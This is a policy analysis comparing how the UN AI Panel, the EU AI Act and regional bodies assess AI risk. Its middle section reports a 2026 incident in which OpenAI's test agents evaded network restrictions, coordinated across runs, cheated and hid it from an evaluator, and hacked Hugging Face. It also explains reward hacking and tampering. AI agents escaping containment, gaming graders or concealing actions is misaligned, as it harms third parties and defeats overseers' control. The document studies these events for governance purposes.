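Signatories of the Code must assess biological risk regardless of what either body concludes, so a provider can't drop the assessment because a trial found no significant effect. The Code lists human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, as a possible evaluation method. A provider could cite Hong and colleagues in its Model Report, but would have to explain why results from mid-2025 models apply to a newer one.

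That would be difficult to argue. The leading models when the trial began included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participants gained access to GPT-5 only on day 28, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has kept doubling every 4.6 months, the rate in the UN Panel's chart, it has grown about tenfold since the trial ended. The Panel also reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

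Better software skills do not improve anyone's manual dexterity, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But some of the obstacles were intellectual. The AI models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they warn against treating the trial's results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is therefore good evidence that written tests overstated the practical help AI models could give in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

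### The glyphosate precedent

Better studies would not necessarily bring the scientific bodies and the regulators into agreement. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on pesticides, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Differences in their methods explain most of the disagreement, though many people assumed that one of the agencies must have been incompetent or corrupt.

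IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer and grades the strength of the evidence, but it does not estimate how many people will get cancer at ordinary levels of exposure. Later in 2015 it put red meat in the same category as glyphosate. This does not mean the two are equally dangerous. EFSA was advising on whether the EU should renew its approval of glyphosate, so it also had to work out how much people could safely consume.

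However, the difference between hazard and risk doesn't explain everything, because EFSA also gave an opinion on the hazard. The two bodies examined different materials and, in part, different studies:

| | IARC | EFSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Glyphosate and the commercial products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Studies | Publicly available ones | Published ones and companies' unpublished ones |
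| Human evidence of a link with a blood cancer, non-Hodgkin lymphoma | "Limited" | "Very limited" |
| Animal evidence | Sufficient to show cancer | Did not show a carcinogenic hazard |

IARC and EFSA also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. IARC gave weight to statistical trends in which rare tumours became more common as the dose increased. EFSA gave more weight to direct comparisons between treated and untreated animals, and discounted some tumours that appeared only at very high doses. Nearly 100 scientists signed a letter criticising EFSA's approach, which EFSA defended. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diet, so international bodies also differed with each other.

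The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for five years in 2017 and for another ten in 2023. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had refused to release unpublished studies it relied on, and the General Court overturned those refusals in 2019. Until then, outsiders could not fully check why EFSA had reached a different conclusion from the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. The UN Panel might report that frontier models can help novices with dangerous biology, while the AI Office accepts a provider's argument that its model, with safeguards, poses an acceptable risk. Both could be right, because a capability is closer to what IARC assesses and a safeguarded product is closer to what a regulator must judge. But the AI Office would be relying on a confidential Model Report, much as EFSA relied on unpublished studies. Unless it published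 its reasons and a usable summary of the tests, the public could not tell whether the two bodies had asked different questions or one had made a mistake.

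## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident before the UN Panel and the EU

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and both the UN Panel and the European Commission had to respond. Because the event was the same, the differences between their responses come mostly from their mandates and powers.

### What happened

Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

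The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test they were taking, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

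The attack was much larger than people first thought. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They also got into other organisations' environments, and OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). By early September, Hugging Face had not publicly sought to hold OpenAI liable and was working with it to repair the damage.

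Anthropic disclosed in late July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission has dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI together, while the UN Panel wrote its brief about OpenAI's agents.

### The UN Panel's brief

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research on AI agents. The Panel had no investigators of its own and no right to see either company's files.

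METR was able to investigate because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI (2026) had brought in METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to assess how the models behaved, and the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models did on the two networks. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to METR's summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had stressed beforehand that the review would answer specific questions rather than fully investigate root causes. Because the review concentrated on July, the Panel probably had to rely more on OpenAI's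 own account of the events of May and June, though this is an inference from the dates.

The Panel considers people to have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The incident could meet this definition even though people eventually stopped the attack, because one success after several days doesn't establish that they could reliably stop the agents. The definition gives no threshold for reliability, so experts could disagree about whether the incident qualifies.

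In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal that people did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

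The Panel gives two compatible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better isolation and monitoring could fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Training can have this effect because developers reward a model when a grader approves its output. A model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the grading itself (reward tampering). Better isolation would not remove these habits, and a more capable model would be better at finding loopholes and hiding its actions.

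The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way outside a staged experiment. It is weaker evidence for the press release's broader statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the attack doesn't show how often fully protected models would do the same. But developers have good reason to keep running tests with reduced safeguards to find out what a model can do, and the models they test will be increasingly capable.

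The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. One incident could hardly have supported a probability estimate, because nobody knows how many comparable tests ended without an escape or how many escapes went unreported. The Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

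### Options instead of recommendations

The Panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and presented their methods as options for decision-makers. Panel member Qinghua Lu mentioned incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The Panel made no recommendations because its mandate does not let it prescribe policy.

Few readers noticed the distinction. Hindustan Times reported that the UN had "called for a comprehensive review of the technology". Lu's own comment that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" also sounds like advice, although it doesn't specify what governments should do.

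The mandate restricts the Panel's texts much more than its members. On 23 September, two days after the brief appeared, Bengio told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). That month, a group of heads of state also issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) responded to it in *We must pressure AI companies*.

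### The EU's questions

The Commission knew about both companies' incidents before the public did. Its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately and that they would decide later whether to "follow up more formally", according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. At the end of July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". The Commission could have said more, but it had no power to compel answers until 2 August.

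The late-August requests for information were not specific to the July attack. On 9 October, in her opening remarks at the EU Scientific Panel's special meeting on loss of control, Virkkunen said the security questions in those requests included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

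On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, Constantin adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Virkkunen gave a later date for the detailed questions, telling journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent them on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The companies may have received a shorter request in October and a fuller one in November, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

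The EU Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. The European Commission reports that the companies had to list every instance in which a model had breached containment. They also had to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The Commission doesn't date these questions, but they closely resemble the November request, so the panel probably contributed to it.

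At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions. The members then planned their first work on testing methods and on the main risks, including cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting includes no finding about the July attack.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The October headlines about an investigation were therefore premature in the legal sense. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

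### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models that a company has not placed on the market. This makes sense for most experiments, because a model that stays in the laboratory can hardly harm the public. After the summer's attacks, lawmakers and legal experts began to ask whether the Act should cover models still being tested (MLex, 2026).

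Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis by Zhang Ying, explains how the Act's definitions could put the attack outside the Act's scope. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models still in research or prototyping, and a company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market, meaning that it supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time.

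On this reading, OpenAI is not the provider of a model it has never released, so it has no duty under the Act to evaluate that model, secure it or report what it does. The argument fits the facts well, because OpenAI says an internal-only research model was the main driver of the incident.

A Commission official takes a broader view, telling reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face" (quoted in Italian by Punto Informatico). The exemption gives this view some support because it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting in the real world once they reached Hugging Face's servers.

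However, "testing" suggests that somebody chose to run a test there, and MLex notes that it is unclear how the provision applies to an escape. The official's argument also depends on what the model does to others, while the Act's definitions depend on what a developer does with its model. OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone in Europe when the agents escaped. If the Commission relied on this argument alone, it could well lose in court.

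The Commission's case would be stronger if it started from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The AI Act requires both companies to assess and reduce systemic risk from their most capable models on the EU market. OpenAI's tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this approach, the Commission would have to show that the companies had managed the risks of their commercial models badly, and an escape in a test would be evidence of this.

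Some research models may fall under the Act even if nobody outside the company can use them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they use only internally, and considers this especially important for AI systems that help to build their successors. Recital 97 of the Act gives some support to this argument. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model in purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are unaffected. A company that relies on an unreleased model to build its commercial products might therefore have difficulty claiming the exception. However, a recital cannot override the Act's articles, and no court has applied this one to such a case.

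### Whether the companies had to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Herbosch, a member of the EU Scientific Panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One likely reason, inferred from the definitions, is that an attack carried out only by an unreleased model would have no link to a product on the market.

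The Act's definition of a serious incident, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention hacking, but an intrusion into a company's servers would most plausibly count as serious harm to property. It might also breach the rules on fundamental rights if the agents obtained personal data. A smaller intrusion that an outside company quickly repaired might meet none of these conditions.

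The companies' behaviour doesn't resolve the question. The Financial Express describes their July briefings as voluntary, but Virkkunen said in November that the companies always have to report incidents and had done so. The Commission's guidance says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can file one and still argue later that the Act did not apply.

The July attack happened after the duties had begun but before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct that ended in July would be retroactive. A fine would probably be easier to defend if the Commission based it on risk assessments that were still inadequate after 2 August, or on incomplete answers to its questions.

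The exemption also matters for the UN Panel's main concern. If training gives agents harmful goals, the problem begins in a period that the Act largely exempts. The EU can require a provider to check a model for such goals before release, but on the strict reading it can't regulate an earlier training run that produces them. That would change only if a court accepted a broader reading or the Act were amended.

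### Speed, secrecy and power

| | UN Panel | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Published its analysis 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Heard from OpenAI before the disclosure, but had published no findings by early December |
| Confidential information | No right to any | Incident reports and answers from the companies |
| Publicity | Whole brief available to anyone | Speeches, short news items and press reports |
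| Power to compel | None | Can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines |

The UN Panel was faster than the Commission partly because it did not have to decide whether anyone had broken a law. It published its brief 26 days after OpenAI and METR released their reports. The Commission must identify a legal duty, collect evidence and hear the company before it can impose a fine. It used its new powers within weeks, but its specific questions of 6 November came 108 days after OpenAI's announcement.

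The Commission's legal powers have not given it a complete picture of AI incidents. Virkkunen admitted that it had learned of some from the press, and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A formal request can force a company to share what it knows, but not to produce records of an escape it never logged. Outside investigators with direct access to systems can help with this problem. METR's team got such access in July because OpenAI agreed to it. The Commission can now require access for an evaluation, but has not announced one.

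Outsiders can check the UN Panel's work much more easily than the Commission's. They can compare the Panel's brief with METR's and OpenAI's reports, and the Panel has promised to keep earlier versions available if it revises the text. OpenAI still left some matters undisclosed in August, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Commission may have obtained some of the missing details, but the companies' answers are confidential. Much of what the public knows about the Commission's requests comes from Virkkunen's remarks and unnamed sources.

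### Whether either used the other's work

Neither institution has publicly acknowledged using the other's work on the incident. The UN Panel mentions no EU body in its description of its sources. The Commission credits the EU Scientific Panel in its account of the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and doesn't mention the UN brief.

The UN Panel's brief probably still had some influence on the EU Scientific Panel. Bengio belongs to both panels, and the UN Panel published the brief 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting on the same subject, so the EU panel's members had very likely read it. The request for a list of every containment breach also fits the UN Panel's point that no single organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. But any competent investigator would have asked for such a list, so this is weak evidence that the request came from the brief.

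METR is a better-documented link. By March 2026 the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models were evading human oversight (The Irish Times, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR investigators who worked at OpenAI, is almost certainly the Hjalmar Wijk on the Commission's list of EU Scientific Panel members. The Commission doesn't say which members wrote the questions for OpenAI, so it is unclear whether Wijk's knowledge of the case contributed to them.

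The EU supports the UN's scientific work in diplomacy. At the first Global Dialogue, its delegation said that discussions on AI should have "a credible, independent scientific baseline", according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The statement concerned talks between governments and does not commit the AI Office to use the UN Panel's findings when it enforces the Act.

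## Regional rules outside the EU

The EU has both binding rules for companies and a panel of scientists that can warn the regulator about a particular model. None of the three main regional instruments on AI outside the EU has both. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, has a strategy, and the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has voluntary guides.

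| | Legal force | Who has to act | Who oversees it | Expert body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Companies and public authorities | AI Office and national authorities | EU Scientific Panel |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Governments | A conference of the governments that ratify | None |
| AU strategy | None | Governments, if they choose | AU Commission | Advisory group on peace and security; others planned |
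| ASEAN guides | None | Companies and governments, if they choose | ASEAN's digital ministers | Safety network, in preparation |

The treaty, the strategy and the first ASEAN guide all date from 2024, when the international assessments had barely begun. This is partly why they rely on other technical material.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), so the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

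The Council of Europe's AI treaty enters into force just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe). The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if enough of them ratified this month, the treaty could not enter into force before April 2027.

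The Council of Europe says the signatories of its AI convention include all G7 members, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The US looks unlikely to ratify it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista.

The convention places duties on governments and covers their own use of AI and that of companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what model providers must already do in Europe. The convention would change more in countries without such a law.

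Governments that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary four-part method for doing this. Suppose a city wants software to choose which families to check for welfare fraud. Officials would first study how and where the city would use the software to decide how thorough an assessment it needs, then consult the people it might affect. Next, they would rate each possible harm by how serious and likely it is, how many people it would affect and how easily the city could undo it. Finally, they would plan how to prevent or repair the harms.

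This method suits the welfare software because the harm depends on who uses it and on whom. It would not help a government find out whether a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because testing that requires laboratory specialists and access to the model.

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will oversee it. The Conference will review the parties' reports, recommend how to interpret the treaty and hold public hearings, but it will have no scientific panel and no power to impose fines. The treaty does not refer to any international scientific assessment of AI. It could hardly have cited the interim Report, which the British government published on 17 May 2024, the day the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. The public hearings would be a simple way to consider such findings later.

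### The African Union's strategy

African Union ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. It creates no legal duties. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out through their own national strategies, and only six had a stand-alone national strategy when the ministers met. The continental strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027.

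UNESCO gave technical support for the strategy, which recommends using UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment to measure the effects of AI systems. The strategy also recommends that African governments consider foreign legislation, including the EU AI Act and a Canadian bill that lapsed six months later.

The strategy's account of safety risks borrows from a British government paper on generative AI, which sorts threats into digital, political and physical ones. The chapters on regulation and safety do not cite the interim Report, which came out two months before the strategy. But the British paper was part of the preparation for the Bletchley summit, which also led to the Report, so African policy on AI safety already shared some of the Report's intellectual origins.

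The AU planned several expert bodies, including a general advisory board and a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. The most ambitious is a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups wanting to develop large AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. This proposal goes further than the EU's rules, which let a provider release a model without approval. But the strategy does not specify whether the board could refuse an application, and a developer in California would have no obvious reason to apply.

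The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes an existing, narrower body of regional representatives, AU departments, UN bodies and think tanks that reports every six months on what AI means for peace, security and governance. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers asked for periodic reports on emerging risks, with recommendations on regulation. They also called for a common African position and for regulatory frameworks or a charter. They told the AU Commission to explore a centre of excellence, which the strategy had envisaged two years earlier.

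Unlike the UN Panel, the advisory group is allowed to recommend rules and study military uses. Military uses matter a great deal in Africa, because drones have become weapons of choice in several of the continent's conflicts (Dersso and Habu, 2026, *From Optimism to AI Realism*). But the group has no right to see a company's files, and its mandate leaves out much of what an AI regulator would need, such as tests of models that companies and hospitals buy.

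Dersso and Habu also warn that different parts of the AU are making AI policy separately. They want a single framework based on existing African law, including the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. This would be the quickest way to get binding rules, because countries that have ratified the convention already have legal obligations on data, but it would not give those countries people to test AI models.

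### The ASEAN guides

ASEAN adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025. ASEAN Secretary-General Kao (2026) calls the 2024 guide a "baseline standard" for the region in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*.

Both guides draw heavily on frameworks that Singapore had written for its own companies. The 2024 guide includes a template that companies can use to assess the risks of their AI systems, but nobody outside the company has to check the answers. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) observe in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that whether governments adopt or enforce the guidelines depends on their discretion and capacity. The first guide appeared before any edition of the Report, and the second came out in the same month as the first full edition, too early to use it.

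ASEAN makes binding agreements on digital trade. Its economic ministers signed one in Manila on 14 November 2026, according to *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* (Silvestre, 2026). The pact covers AI, but a Philippine trade official said in September that AI agreements within ASEAN usually concern economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers, and that members would negotiate the projects later (SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing*, 2026). The day after the signing, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on AI in small businesses that encourages voluntary frameworks and "internationally recognised AI standards", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. ASEAN therefore looks abroad for technical guidance, but more to standards, which set out what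 companies should do, than to assessments of risk.

The nearest thing to a regional expert body is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which leaders agreed to create in October 2025. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur. In July 2026, Kao expected the network to be formally established by the end of the year. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding, with members whose technical capacity varies widely. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the international network of government testers, so the ASEAN network will probably depend on it for experience in testing advanced models. The other members could benefit if Singapore shared its methods and staff.

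### Countries that cannot test the models themselves

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Testing expertise and computing power are both concentrated where companies build AI. The United States has 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for the rest of the world, including the EU.

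Suppose a health ministry in Ghana wants to know whether nurses can safely use a new model. It can read what the developer has published, but the developer is not impartial. It can look for results from government testers in Britain or Singapore, or from non-profits such as METR, but they may not have tested that model. The fullest evidence may be in a Model Report held by the AI Office in Brussels, which keeps those reports confidential. For a general picture independent of the developer, the ministry would have to rely mainly on the Report and the UN Panel.

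The UN Panel should be the more acceptable of the two in Africa, because eight of its 40 members are nationals of African countries. Only two are from ASEAN countries, the Philippines and Singapore. The panel is also many governments' best chance of influence. Kenya has called for developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers" of AI regulation, according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*.

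But the ministry cannot learn from an annual report on AI in general whether this model gives correct doses in Twi. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* cites a 2025 study in which leading models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Testing a model in a local language takes nurses, translators and some software, but far less computing power than training one. A small regional team could therefore run these tests, which no international body is likely to run for it, and leave the tests for weapons knowledge to others.

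Relying on one source also makes its errors harder to catch. If the UN Panel underestimated a danger, the EU Scientific Panel might notice and say so, but an AU or ASEAN government without its own experts would probably repeat the mistake in its policy.

### Whether companies take EU rules abroad

People in these countries might still benefit from the AI Act if companies followed it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the "Brussels effect". Spiniello (2026) explains in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that European laws affect foreign firms because access to the EU market is valuable. A firm that must meet the EU's standard anyway may find it cheaper to sell one product worldwide than to make two.

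Nicolas Moës, chief executive of the AI policy organisation The Future Society, said at a conference in New York in September 2026 that rules in California and the EU were forcing companies to adapt their models globally. The argument is that training a frontier model costs so much that companies will build a single version that meets the strictest standard (El Cronista).

Because training is expensive, a company will probably use the same model everywhere, but it is less likely to use the same safeguards, since it can cheaply switch filters, features or whole products on and off by country. The effect should therefore be strongest for rules that a company cannot comply with in Europe alone. If it tests a model's knowledge of nerve agents for the AI Office, the result holds for every copy, and if it protects the model's parameters from theft, they are protected for customers outside Europe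 too. Warnings to users and age checks, however, are easy to confine to Europe.

There is little evidence that the Act has changed GPAI models outside the EU. Most of the Code's large American signatories sell much the same models around the world, but they might have behaved in the same way without the Act. Several of them had published similar measures before the Code appeared, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks. A convincing case would be a safeguard that a company introduced only because the Code required it and then also applied in Asia or Africa. El Cronista's account of the conference does not include one. A clear recent case of one government's decision changing models everywhere is the American export-control directive that Anthropic had to obey in June 2026.

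Companies also have another option, which is to stay out of Europe for a while:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had raised questions.
- Apple released its AI features for iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.
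- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built on the model.

These cases show that a company can respond to EU law without changing its product elsewhere. Meta only had to add a paragraph to Llama's licence, not train a European version. The cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act itself, because all three happened before its duties for GPAI providers began in August 2025, and the disputes were mostly about privacy and competition. Two of the three were delays, which suggests that the European market is too valuable for most large companies to give up for long.

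Even where European safeguards spread to other countries, the evidence behind them mostly stays with EU regulators. The EU AI Act requires providers to give their test results to the AI Office, but not to regulators in countries such as Ghana or Indonesia. A ministry in Ghana could therefore be using a model tested to European standards and still be unable to find out what the tests showed.

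## Whether law should be tied to international findings

The AI Act does not mention the Report or the UN Panel, so officials in Brussels are not required to consult either. Legislators could change this. Laws in other fields give outside experts' findings some legal weight, and in September 2026 leaders from 20 countries suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards for AI.

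### Four ways to link a law to outside findings

Legislators have roughly four options, which differ in who has the last word.

| Link | Effect of a new finding | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention | None, unless officials choose to use it | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Duty to take it into account | Officials must consider it but can decide otherwise | The EU's climate law and the IPCC's reports |
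| Automatic update | The rule changes without a further decision | Portugal's pension age, which follows life expectancy |
| Shared body | Governments set a common limit, which binds all of them | The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer |

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the science at least every four years, and governments can then decide to phase out a chemical faster. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both developing and developed countries is enough. The new schedule binds even the governments that voted against it.

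Portuguese law sets the pension age with a formula based on a single statistic, life expectancy, so the age can change without a meeting or a vote by politicians. In 2023 it fell by three months because the pandemic had shortened life expectancy.

It would be hard to write a formula like that for AI. Suppose the UN Panel reported in May 2027 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third. If the Act's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is meant to cover models as capable as those it covered before, it should fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should probably rise, because the leading developers would also use the better algorithms. Legislators would have to choose between these aims before they could write the formula.

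### What the AI Act's text requires

The EU AI Act contains only weak duties to take international work into account. Article 56 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires the AI Office to encourage and help with drafting codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". The European Commission's *Recital 116* also applies this to reviewing and adapting the codes, and lets the Office consult the EU Scientific Panel.

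Neither text specifies which approaches count. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, the AI safety institutes, the OECD and international standards bodies. Most of these cover what companies should do or how to test, whereas the Report and the UN Panel describe what researchers know. The Code's drafters did take the clause into account. Their third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, cites Article 56 and lists international approaches among its influences, but it leaves out the Report, which the clause did not require them to name.

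According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the people who write standards under Article 40 must take existing international standards into account, but only those "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". In principle this could link EU law strongly to international standards, because the European Commission explains that a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it in full under agreements such as the one between CEN and the international standards body ISO.

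In practice the condition excludes a lot. The Joint Research Centre found that international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, a standard written for a bank that scores loan applicants with AI may focus on the risk of lending to people who won't repay and barely cover the risk of wrongly refusing an applicant.

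Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act comes closest to an updating rule. It requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, and international assessments cover both. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary and doesn't have to consult any outside finding first. It has not changed the threshold so far, and no outside body can force it to explain why.

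### How the climate law names the IPCC

The *European Climate Law* (2021) requires the EU to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Article 3 makes the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change the EU's point of reference on climate science. The board must be guided by "the best available and most recent scientific evidence ...". The IPCC's reports are the main source, but the clause also covers other international bodies.

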